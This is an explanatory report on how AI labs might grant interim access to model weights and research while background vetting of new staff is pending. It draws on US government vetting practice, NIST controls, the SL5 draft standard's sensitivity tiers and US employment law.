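# Interim access to sensitive AI systems while staff vetting is pending

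## Why people get access before vetting is finished

An organization grants interim access when it lets someone use sensitive systems before it has finished vetting that person. Suppose an AI lab hires an engineer who starts on Monday, but her background check will take months. Her team works on an unreleased model, and much of the daily work involves the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The lab can pay her to wait, or it can let her in early under certain conditions. The US government has a standing procedure for the same problem when it hires for classified work, but AI labs have said very little about how they handle it.

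### What vetting consists of

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history and ties to decide whether to trust them with a given kind of access. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides the US government's version into as many as six steps. It starts with a conditional job offer. The applicant then fills out a detailed personal questionnaire and, for some posts, gives fingerprints. The agency reads the answers and runs quick database checks on credit, identity, citizenship and criminal records. Next, an investigator verifies the answers, pulls further records and, where the post calls for it, interviews the applicant and people who know them. In the adjudication step, a trained official weighs the file against written standards and decides. People who pass go into continuous vetting, in which an automated system keeps checking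 databases for signs of problems such as criminal activity and suspicious finances.

Interim clearance comes at the third step, after the database checks and before the investigation. The agency bases its decision on what the applicant chose to disclose and what a few databases contain, before anyone has talked to a former manager. Walsh and colleagues describe the decision as temporary. The agency can withdraw interim clearance at any time, and some agencies never grant it. The decision also has no bearing on the final outcome, so someone who is denied interim clearance may still pass the full process.

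Passing vetting does not by itself give a person access. In the US system, a person sees classified information only if the agency has found them eligible, granted the clearance, and confirmed that they need to know that particular information. Likewise, even if the engineer's check turns up nothing, she should not be reading the weights of a model that another team is training. While the check is still running, the lab cannot hurry the judgment about her, but it can choose how much access to give her. Most of the practical flexibility in interim access comes from that choice.

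### The rule and the exception

The default is to screen people before giving them access. Control PS-3 in SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires organizations to screen people "prior to authorizing access to the system" and to rescreen them later under conditions each organization sets for itself. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft standard for AI labs, reproduces PS-3 word for word. The control has no clause for people whose screening is still under way.

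PS-3 ties the amount of screening to the risk the organization has assigned to the post. A lab could therefore comply on paper by running only a two-day database search and calling it "screening". But once the lab has decided that a role requires a full investigation, granting access after the database search alone is an exception to its own rule. Thiergart and colleagues allow that exception in a single sentence, which permits provisional access during vetting only with compensating controls. These are safeguards that an organization uses in place of a requirement it cannot yet meet, in this case completed vetting. The draft leaves the controls to a separate framework document, which also sorts posts into five tiers of sensitivity.

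Existing employees may also need interim access, because under the draft, labs would rescreen anyone who moves into a more sensitive tier. In August 2026, an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Had OpenAI been following the draft, it would have had to rescreen every engineer whose new job was in a more sensitive tier and decide on interim access for the whole group at once. Withholding access until screening was finished would have delayed work to fix the company's security.

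### What a lab has to protect, and from whom

Model weights come first on most lists of what to protect in an AI system. RAND (2024) explains why in a report on securing them. Reproducing a leading model takes the training data, the algorithms and an enormous amount of computing power. Someone who has stolen the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND compared a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 with an estimated half a cent or less to run a thousand tokens (word fragments) through a model. Those are 2024 figures for an old model, but running a model still costs far less than training one. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

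Weights are bulky, running to terabytes for the largest models, so a lab has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy on its way out. RAND adds that most people who use weights in their work don't need to read the raw file and can go through an interface that resists copying. The engineer who starts on Monday might be able to run experiments on the unreleased model for months without ever being able to take a copy of it.

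Research insights are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study from RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), defines them as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. It reports that for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor who learns these techniques saves that much time and money. The techniques sit in code, documents and people's heads, and are small enough to leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Experts consulted for the study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. Even after a lab revokes someone's interim access, that person still knows what they learned in three weeks of team meetings.

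Thiergart and colleagues' list of critical assets includes the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the data that goes into them (which an attacker could poison) and their outputs (which an attacker could use to train an imitation). They also give special attention to the cryptographic keys that protect the models, since encrypted weights are only as safe as the key. An insider can damage several of these assets without stealing anything, for example by planting a backdoor in training data.

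Unreleased models can be more dangerous than anything the public can buy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes some that labs keep for internal use, including models with the safeguards left off for testing and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study the result. A lab's insiders also include contractors as well as its own employees, and the essay describes an incident at Anthropic in April 2026 in which access given to an outside contractor reportedly let an unauthorized group reach the company's Mythos Preview model.

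Thiergart and colleagues design for the most capable attackers, meaning an operation on the scale of 1,000 highly expert people working for years with a state's backing and a budget of up to $1 billion. Recruiting or planting an employee is one of the cheaper things such an operation could do. NDTV reports a recent case on a much smaller scale, in which the US Justice Department announced on October 13, 2026 the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and none of them concerns model weights. Because they involve someone who already had the job, they bear on later monitoring at least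 as much as on the check before hiring.

### RAND's five security levels

People now rate the labs on a scale from RAND's 2024 report, which grades a system by the strongest attacker the system can likely stop. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates or insider threats. SL2 falls between those two. SL4 means stopping most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which are mostly states in practice, and SL5 means stopping the top-priority operations of the best of those institutions. The "insider" of SL3 is presumably someone acting alone or for ordinary criminals, because an employee working for a foreign intelligence service has that service's resources and belongs at a higher level.

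No lab has published an audited score, so the available figures are estimates by informed outsiders. In *Security*, a talk given that May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3, with perhaps a few advanced labs starting on SL4 and some labs much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group behind the draft standard, but she told her audience that the estimate was her own. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at broadly SL3 and said a few of Anthropic's measures come close to SL4. The Institute for Security and Technology states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5.

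All of these people are arguing for more security, so they have some reason to stress the gap. Even so, SL3 may be too generous a rating for protection against insiders. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told NDTV that staff had long worried about how widely information circulated there, and that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. That is hard to reconcile with SL3, since a system that meets that standard can likely stop an insider. However, the complaints go back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the company has since begun to change course. If access is that broad, a newcomer with an ordinary account can reach most of the sensitive material before vetting is finished.

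### What labs have said about screening their staff

The public record is thin, and much of it comes from one newspaper. In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had begun screening employees and recruits more tightly because they feared foreign governments would use compromised workers to get at their technology. The story, summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, relied on unnamed sources working directly with the companies. In 2025 the newspaper reported "enhanced vetting of staff" and stricter control of sensitive information at OpenAI, again citing unnamed sources, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*. The spokesperson quoted in City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* mentioned only heavy investment in security and privacy programs.

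In a 2025 blog post, which NBC Los Angeles covered in *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices*, Anthropic promised "multiple clearance levels" for employees, permissions set by role, and training on insider risk. The plan leaves open what a person must pass to reach each level and what happens to someone who is still waiting to pass.

The industry's joint guidance is no more detailed. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has published an *Issue Brief* on basic security practices with a section on insider threats. It recommends giving people the least access they need, requiring two or more administrators for critical operations, monitoring behavior and training staff, but it does not list background checks. The recommended measures are sensible, and several could serve as compensating controls.

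In April 2026, US Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). In the text from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they first ask how each company vets and monitors people in privileged roles. They also ask how many people have privileged access. The senators probably asked because the companies had not published this information.

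No lab appears to have published rules on who may grant interim access, to which systems, and for how long. Some labs may have such rules but keep them private, and there is a decent argument for doing so, since published rules show attackers where security is weak. The labs' closest public involvement is through the SL5 draft, which contains one sentence on provisional access. Its contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

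### What waiting costs and what early access risks

The case for early access is mostly about speed. In a post that NDTV quotes, Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders under competitive pressure "can't sacrifice velocity for security." He was describing how the companies behave. In response to the broader criticism, OpenAI says that it invests heavily in its security program and that its recent actions show the program working. Thiergart wants far more security than the labs have, but she said in her talk that US clearance processes are too slow for the AI industry. Labs also can't simply use those processes, because an applicant needs a sponsor, either a government agency or a contractor that already holds clearance, as Walsh and colleagues explain. This may become somewhat easier, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists help with personnel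 vetting among the things that federal agencies may offer willing AI companies, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* in Just Security.

Keeping unvetted staff out also slows down their cleared colleagues. When OpenAI restricted access to the project that became its o1 model, only people cleared for it could discuss it in shared office space. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. The company later loosened these rules. Under rules like these, an engineer whose vetting is pending cannot sit in on her own team's conversations about the project.

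Hiring is another reason to grant access early. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and argues that rules restricting such people will push them toward competitors abroad. It also describes something close to a natural experiment. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department required a license for any foreign person to use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on June 30. People in the industry say confidently that such restrictions and slow vetting cause losses, and they are probably right, but nobody seems to have published a figure for the work lost in those two and a half weeks or for the hires that any lab has lost to slow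 vetting.

The risk of granting access early is just as hard to measure. It depends first on how often the later stages of vetting turn up a reason to refuse someone who passed the database checks, and no lab has published that rate. If they almost never do, waiting achieves very little. If they do for one person in fifty, to use an illustrative figure, a lab that gives 300 people early access in a year is letting in about six whom it would have turned away after full vetting. Thiergart and colleagues also call private vetting "inherently limited," so the engineer's completed check will be weaker evidence than it sounds, and waiting for it achieves less. For the same reason, a lab would be unwise to drop its other precautions when the check comes back clean.

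The balance favors caution, at least for the most valuable assets, because a lab can recover from delaying access much more easily than from granting it to the wrong person. Making an honest engineer wait three months loses the lab three months of her work, but if a dishonest one copies the weights in her first week, the lab can't undo the theft by firing her, suing her or helping to prosecute her. Yet managers feel the delay with every hire, while a theft may never happen while they are in charge. One would expect them to err toward early access, and the complaints from OpenAI's former staff suggest that some did.

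The conflict is serious only for a small number of jobs. Just Security suggests that most employees need just a check of their legal status and a search of the official lists, and that only the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards warrant the most rigorous scrutiny. If that is right, a lab can let most new employees start quickly without much worry, provided it knows which jobs need the most scrutiny.

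## Sorting roles by the damage their access allows

Before looking at any applicant, a lab has to decide which jobs need the most scrutiny. Otherwise, if an engineer due to start on Monday has passed a database search, nobody can tell her manager whether her vetting is complete or she would be starting on interim access, because the lab hasn't defined a complete check for her job.

### Rating the position first

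Control PS-2 of NIST's SP 800-53 catalog requires an organization to give every position a risk designation, set screening criteria for the people who will fill it, and review the designations at intervals it chooses. NIST's commentary, which Thiergart and colleagues reprint in the SL5 draft, describes how the US government does this. An official uses a position's duties to estimate how much damage the person holding it could do through misconduct, and that estimate determines how deep the background investigation goes.

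The US Office of Personnel Management's *Position Designation System* (2017) sets out four steps for sorting positions by potential damage. For many positions, the official has to consider harm to both national security and public trust, and some duties count under both. A position that gets either of the top two national security ratings automatically gets the high-risk rating for public trust too. A lab could similarly rate each job separately for theft and for sabotage, then apply the stricter result.

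The U.S. Army reminds its staff that a designation applies to a position's duties, not to the person doing them, and that a position can be sensitive even if it involves no classified information. The rating is therefore not a judgment of anyone's character, and an engineer with a clean record still has to wait for the full check if her job calls for one.

If an organization doesn't sort roles by the damage their access allows, people may end up with classified information or privileged access to computer systems without the investigation and adjudication their duties require, according to a Defense Department checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2013). In effect, they have interim access that nobody decided to grant, and it has no end date because nobody knows a check is missing.

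Who does the rating also matters. At the US Department of Commerce, the hiring manager fills in an automated designation tool and the organization then validates the result, according to the department's *Position Sensitivity* page. The hiring manager knows the work best but also wants the new person to start soon, and a lower rating makes that happen faster. A lab that let hiring managers rate roles without validating the results would probably end up with a lot of low ratings.

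Ratings also become outdated. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, requires a review at least every three years, according to Cloudaware's *PS-2 Position Risk Designation (L)(M)(H)*. Thiergart and colleagues ask for one every year and whenever a position's duties or access change significantly. The shorter interval suits AI labs better because someone hired to build a billing page may be helping with a training run six months later under the same job title.

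Once a lab has rated a job, it knows which checks the job requires and therefore which ones are missing on the first day. The SL5 draft's sentence on provisional access makes no exception for any tier, so as written, even a person awaiting clearance to hold model weights could start early under compensating controls. A lab would be wise to be stricter and decide in advance that some ratings allow no interim access.

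### What the SL5 draft says about its tiers

The draft is the only detailed public scheme for rating jobs at AI labs that has had substantial input from the labs' own security staff. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an early version, 0.1, dated March 2026 and updated on June 4. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and no lab has to follow it.

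The June version of the screening rule in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* presents the tiers as one of two paths the group is developing. A lab could adopt the tiers without any government's agreement. The other path is a formal partnership in which government investigators and adjudicators vet lab staff under their existing authority. The task force considers the government path stronger and calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research.

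Under the tier scheme, a lab assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to "covered models" (those the lab has decided need SL5 protection) and to infrastructure that security depends on. In the March text, SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access and SenL-5 covers custody of the weights, with custodians confined to separate compartments. The draft leaves the boundaries between the middle tiers to the separate framework document.

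The middle tiers are easier to tell apart by what people sign. At SenL-1 and SenL-2, they sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the lab monitors them. At SenL-3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel and acknowledge dual authorization, the rule that certain actions need two people's approval. Custodians at SenL-5 accept special protocols for their role and restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

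These obligations roughly indicate what the drafters were worried about. A duty to report foreign contacts makes little sense unless a foreign service might want to recruit the person, so the drafters probably considered recruitment a serious concern starting at SenL-3. Restrictions after employment make sense for someone whose knowledge stays dangerous after they lose access.

Vetting and monitoring also get stricter at higher levels. The lab interviews people at SenL-4 and SenL-5, as well as their references. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of a custodian's activity on restricted systems at the highest. The lab rescreens people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, a surprisingly small difference given how much more damage a custodian can do.

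Access agreements suit interim access because people sign them before they get access, whether or not their vetting is complete. A lab can therefore hold a newcomer to the full obligations of her tier from the first day. If she later fails vetting, she has already promised to keep what she learned confidential. The promise won't stop a spy, but it gives an honest person clear rules and the lab grounds to act when someone breaks them.

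The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. A lab that had rated no jobs before making that choice would have to rate all of them, identify which employees needed deeper checks, and run those checks while everyone kept working. Until the checks were finished, many existing staff would in effect have interim access. Rating jobs costs little compared with building a secure facility, so a lab has no good reason to wait until it has chosen to pursue SL5.

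### Five jobs on the scale

A job's rating depends mostly on what the person could copy, what they could alter, and what they would learn, but also on whether the lab could undo the damage. The table applies these four criteria to five common roles at a lab building toward SL5. The tiers are inferences from the draft's wording, not ratings by the task force, whose framework document could place some of these jobs differently.

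| Role | Could copy | Could alter | Would learn | Can the lab undo the harm? | Inferred tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Applicants' files and staff lists | Hiring records | Which teams are growing and who works on them | Partly: it can recheck a suspicious hire but cannot recall leaked names | SenL-1 |
| Product engineer | Product code | Features that customers use | Launch plans, and research methods if code access is broad | Mostly: it can restore earlier code | SenL-2 |
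| Interpretability researcher | Data on a model's internal workings, or the weights if safeguards are poor | Experiments and findings about the model's safety | How an unreleased model works | Not if weights or methods leak | SenL-4 |
| Cluster administrator | Any unencrypted data on the machines | Permissions, activity logs and system software | How the defenses fit together | Partly: it can rebuild machines but cannot recover stolen data | SenL-4 |
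| Weight custodian | The weights of protected models | The weights, and possibly the keys that protect them | Where the weights are and how the lab guards them | No, once a copy is outside | SenL-5 |

The recruiter's low tier is the easiest to dispute. She has no access to models, but she could tell a foreign service which researchers are unhappy, or help a planted applicant past the first interview. SenL-1 seems right as long as other people make the hiring decisions and the security team runs the checks. A recruiter who fills custodian posts probably belongs a tier or two higher.

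The level of vetting the product engineer needs depends mostly on how widely the lab shares its code. If she can see only the code for her product, SenL-2 is enough. If code access is as open as NDTV's sources said it was at OpenAI, the same job needs SenL-3 or higher. The lab could then raise the level of vetting for hundreds of engineers or restrict what they can read. Restricting access will usually be quicker, and it also helps protect against people who have already passed vetting.

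Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of models, and Thiergart and colleagues list this work, alongside training, as requiring direct access to weights. They would have it done inside Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of the network that hold the weights of protected models. But no one could program interactively in an enclave, and all code would need testing and a cryptographic signature before it ran there. Researchers would submit experiments and get results back without handling the weights file themselves, which is the main argument for rating the role SenL-4 rather than SenL-5.

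That argument fails if researchers keep weights on their own machines. A researcher who does so has a custodian's access, whatever her title, and the lab should rate her role accordingly until it moves the weights. The same applies to the engineer who starts on Monday if she would handle the weight files herself. If the lab gave her an interface instead of the files, her role would get a lower rating before the lab had completed any checks on her.

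The cluster administrator keeps the machines running and may never open a research document. But administrators can often change who has access to what, and some can also edit the logs that would show the change, which is especially dangerous because it lets them hide what they did. A lab that rated jobs only by their closeness to research would therefore badly underrate this one. The SenL-4 rating depends on the administrator holding no encryption keys and being unable to alter the logs. If either condition fails, SenL-5 is the safer rating.

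The draft also has a physical access rule that doesn't fit the scale well. Thiergart and colleagues put every access point to the SL5 network inside physically hardened areas called Red Zones, where only people at SenL-5 may go unescorted. Read literally, this means a SenL-4 researcher needs an escort whenever she works. The lab would have to employ many escorts or promote much of its research staff to SenL-5, in which case the top tier would no longer be a small group of custodians.

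The June revision may imply a narrower rule, since its new screening text refers to people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, which are only part of the Red Zones. But the web edition of the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for anyone who is alone in any Red Zone. Until the task force settles this, a lab using the draft can't tell how many people it would have to vet at the highest level.

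### Credentials and knowledge

A lab can cancel an administrator's credentials in minutes, which ends his access if he has copied nothing, but a researcher whose credentials are canceled still knows what she learned in meetings. A single rating for each role can hide this difference, which matters a great deal when deciding what access to give people while their vetting is pending.

RAND's study of algorithmic insights is the most thorough public treatment of this second problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an insight can leak and define five security levels for insights, to match RAND's levels for weights. The levels describe the protection an organization would need against a given attacker, and RAND leaves the organization to decide whether that protection is worth the cost. The ratings are based on expert judgment and a literature review, so they are better evidence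 of which leak routes are plausible than of how often anyone uses those routes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues chiefly recommend compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that fewer people and devices hold the complete picture. The division gets stricter from the second level upward. The third level adds formal data classification, an insider-threat program and network separation. The top two levels include isolated facilities, vetting to government standards and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They expect security and productivity to conflict more over insights than over weights, because protecting what people know means restricting how they talk to each other all day.

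A lab can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organization that protects its weights at level four and its insights at level two because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That organization could reasonably let new researchers attend technical meetings while keeping them well away from the weights. One that was more worried about losing its methods would keep them out of the meetings too. The two can't be fully separated, since anyone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

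During interim access, the order in which a newcomer gains access matters more than how many accounts she has. She can begin with systems where the lab can both revoke her access and repair any damage, such as product code with a full history of changes. Detailed explanations of unpublished training methods should come last, even though a slide deck seems less dangerous than a server holding model weights. Labs tend to do the reverse, because a good first week normally consists of introducing new colleagues to the team's best ideas.

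A researcher who knows nothing about the team's methods often can't contribute much, which limits how far any lab can take this approach. It works best where the lab has already divided its research into compartments, so that a newcomer can learn one part thoroughly and do useful work there. Without compartments, her manager has to choose between telling her almost everything and leaving her idle.

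Vetting also helps prevent only some of these leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat employees who accidentally disclose information, in casual conversation or conference talks, as a major risk. A background check screens for dishonesty and outside pressure but reveals little about whether someone is indiscreet. A careless researcher is therefore about as dangerous after clearance as before, and a lab that blames all its leaks on unvetted newcomers will neglect the other causes.

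Knowledge loses value with time as competitors discover the same techniques independently and better ones replace them. This may be the strongest practical reason for the restrictions that custodians accept on leaving. If a custodian has to wait a year before joining a rival, his knowledge will be at least a year old, and in a field that moves this fast much of it may be obsolete. The same reasoning favors teaching newcomers older methods before giving them access to the most recent ones.

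### Contractors, vendors and outside evaluators

Any scheme that rates positions can miss people who don't hold one. According to the Defense Department's checklist, contractors are not assigned to positions within the department's own organization. Labs have the same gap, and the Mythos Preview incident at Anthropic suggests it can matter. A contractor with an administrator's powers can do everything listed in the administrator's row of the table.

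Thiergart and colleagues cover outside developers by giving them Sensitivity Levels (SenLs) under the same framework as employees. Anyone below SenL-5, including vendors, needs an escort in a Red Zone. An escort makes more sense than months of vetting for someone who comes twice a year to fix the cooling system.

Under NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Access Agreements*, a contractor's agreement should state the person's level and method of access. It may also limit access to certain hours or places, or to people who have passed additional vetting. A lab could write the same limits into the agreement of an employee whose vetting is pending. These limits are probably easier to introduce for contractors, who are used to detailed terms.

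Outside evaluators are harder to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs embed third-party evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. It is unclear whether either company has said how it will vet these evaluators. They will need some vetting, because an evaluator who can test an unreleased model properly may learn as much about it as many employees do.

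*Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, draws on engagement with 39 experts. Much of the work took place in virtual workshops between October and December 2025, with some participants from frontier labs. Participants mapped the risks of different evaluations and types of access, and helped produce an Access–Risk Matrix and ways to reduce those risks. This is close to the logic of PS-2, since an evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model poses a different risk from one who examines its internals. By the table's reasoning, the first might fit SenL-2 and the second SenL-4.

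However, the obligations at those higher tiers suit evaluators badly. People at SenL-3 and above accept limits on secondary employment, but an embedded evaluator works for another organization by design. Nondisclosure agreements are also a problem, because evaluators must be able to report alarming findings. A lab would need to write separate terms for evaluators that protect its weights and methods but leave them free to criticize the lab.

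Letting the lab do the vetting also creates a conflict of interest. The lab can reject a demanding evaluator on security grounds that it never has to explain, or let the check drag on until after a launch. Having a government body or an independent organization run the checks would reduce that temptation, though the lab could still fairly object to someone it had real evidence against. Evaluators who start before their checks are complete will also be on interim access, and someone other than the lab should probably have a say in how long it lasts.

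## Which checks a private lab may run, and how long they take

Once a lab has rated the engineer's job, it can order the checks the job requires. If she has always lived in the United States and the lab runs the checks at the same time, it can expect most of the results within two or three weeks. Vetting takes months if she has lived in several countries or the people who know her are slow to reply.

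The table lists the usual checks roughly in the order a lab can do them. The times are working estimates for the United States, because no lab appears to have published its own figures.

| Check | What it can show | Usual time | What a private employer cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the documents look genuine and match the person | Same day | The issuing government's own files |
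| Right to work | Whether she may legally take the job | Up to three business days after she starts | The immigration file behind her status |
| Criminal records | Convictions and pending cases in the courts searched | One to five business days; weeks for some foreign records | Sealed records and, in most cases, the FBI's fingerprint file |
| Employment and education | Dates, job titles and degrees | Two days to two weeks; longer abroad | Why she really left a job, if the employer won't tell |
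| Credit | Debts, defaults and bankruptcies | Same day | Foreign accounts and undeclared income |
| Sanctions lists | Whether a government has publicly listed her | Minutes, or a day or two to rule out a false match | Classified watchlists |
| Public sources | Papers, patents, company posts, public statements | Hours to several days | Private messages and accounts |
| References | How people who worked with her judge her | One to three weeks | What earlier government investigators learned |
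| Subject interview | Her account of gaps, foreign ties and money trouble | A few hours, plus a week or two to arrange | Whether an answer is true when no record exists |

The identity check comes first because the records searches depend on it. A conviction search looks up court records by name and birth date, so an impostor using a real person's details benefits from that person's clean record and good credit. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of people "seeking employment under false identities" in the filing for its stock market listing in November 2026. The company also told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, but that description is too general to show which checks it uses. For any job near model weights, it makes sense to have someone meet the new hire and compare her face with her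 passport, even if the rest of the hiring was done by video.

US law lets people start work before their employer has finished checking that they are authorized to work. The new hire fills in her part of the federal Form I-9 by her first day, and the employer has three business days to examine her documents. Employers who also use E-Verify, the government's online system, usually get an answer within seconds. If the records don't match, the employee has eight federal working days to start resolving the problem, and meanwhile the employer may not fire or suspend her because of it. A lab that cut off her access over an unresolved mismatch could break that rule.

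Private employers have no single database of US convictions to search, so screening companies combine commercial databases with searches of court records in the places the applicant has lived. The FBI's file is more complete, but an employer generally needs a specific law authorizing it to request a check. A clean result is weak evidence that an applicant is not a spy, since an intelligence service choosing someone to plant would avoid anyone with a criminal record.

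Former employers often confirm only dates and job titles because they fear being sued. Published papers help when the candidate is a researcher, since they show where someone worked and with whom, and the co-authors are easy to find. Foreign universities can take weeks to confirm a degree.

Debt matters because an outsider could use money to tempt someone who owes it. California allows employers to use credit reports only for certain kinds of jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. That covers an engineer on an unreleased model but may not cover a recruiter. The state also bars employers from demanding applicants' social media passwords, so the lab must keep its search to public sources. That search can still reveal an applicant's religion or pregnancy, which the lab cannot legally hold against them. The lab can reduce the risk of doing so by having someone outside the hiring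 team do the search and pass on only what is relevant to security.

Reference checks take the longest because they depend on when other people are available. The applicant will name people who like her, so a careful interviewer asks each reference to suggest someone else to talk to. The subject interview is the lab's best chance to ask about foreign ties and follow up on vague answers, although interviews may not reliably catch trained spies.

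The quick checks mostly detect ordinary dishonesty and money trouble. The references and the interview, which bear most directly on recruitment by a foreign state, finish last. Someone on interim access has therefore usually passed only the checks that matter least against the attackers the SL5 draft is designed to stop.

### The Private SF-86

Under the SL5 draft, vetting at every tier starts with a disclosure packet that Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86." It is named after Standard Form 86, the US government's questionnaire for people seeking national security posts. The government form runs to more than a hundred pages and covers, among other things, ten years of homes and jobs, close contacts and relatives abroad, foreign travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health history. A lab would ask for a similarly full account and check it against sources that a private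 company may lawfully consult. The interviews at SenL-4 and SenL-5 are in addition to the packet.

The draft describes the packet in a single sentence, and the SL5 Task Force's June revision of the screening rule doesn't mention it. The task force may have moved the detail to its separate framework document, or it may be reconsidering the idea.

Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while lying on a private employer's version is usually just grounds for dismissal. Government investigators can also compare the answers with law enforcement, immigration and intelligence records. A lab can check a claimed degree or job, but it may have no way to discover that an applicant left out a cousin in a foreign ministry.

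Some parts of government vetting would also be illegal for a private lab to copy. California bars most employers from asking applicants about past cannabis use or about arrests that didn't lead to conviction. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical questions before a job offer. After an offer, an employer may ask them only if it asks everyone entering that kind of job. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026) lists all 13 guidelines that government adjudicators use. They include sexual behavior and psychological conditions, and a private employer that asked about either would risk a lawsuit. Just Security suggests that labs adapt the guidelines for their most sensitive roles and names foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability as factors to weigh.

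Walsh and colleagues tell applicants that leaving out or misrepresenting information is itself a serious breach of trust, and that they can lose their clearance for it. This government practice carries over well to a private lab, provided the lab's question was lawful. The lab can assess a bankruptcy that an engineer discloses, but if she hides it, she has shown that she will conceal the truth when it is inconvenient.

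Using the packet at every tier seems excessive. A recruiter at SenL-1 would have to disclose almost as much as a custodian, and the lab would have to protect all of it. In 2015 the US government announced that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including many SF-86 forms. A foreign intelligence service that stole a lab's records would learn which custodians were in debt and which had family abroad. A short form for the lower tiers would reduce the amount of personal information that could be stolen.

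An applicant probably needs a week or two to complete the packet, much of it spent looking up old addresses. A lab that sends the packet with the job offer can use her notice period at her old job for the paperwork and the checks. For many hires, the lab would then finish the checks before the first day, so they would not need interim access.

### How US law affects the timing

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies whenever a lab buys a background report from an outside company. Before ordering the report, the lab must tell the applicant in a separate document and get her written permission, which takes minutes online. If the lab plans to reject her because of something in the report, it must first send her a copy and a summary of her rights, and give her a reasonable time to respond. The act doesn't specify how many days, but many employers wait five business days.

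Someone who has already started may therefore still have access for a week after learning that the lab intends to reject her. The notice is fair, since background reports contain errors and sometimes describe a different person with the same name. But a lab that grants interim access should work out with a lawyer beforehand how far it may cut that access during the notice period. The act also covers decisions that harm current employees, so a sudden cut might itself require notice.

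California, where most of the leading US labs have their headquarters, has a stricter law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. If an applicant ticks a box asking for a copy of any report the lab buys on her character or reputation, the lab must send it within three business days of receiving it. Outside agencies generally may not report convictions more than seven years old. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because nobody should give a candidate the counterintelligence assessment about them.

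His complaint applies mainly to reports from outside agencies. A lab whose own staff do the research has more freedom, although it generally must still give the applicant, within seven days, any public records it collects on her. That freedom is a reason for labs to hire their own analysts. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, but those people watch existing staff.

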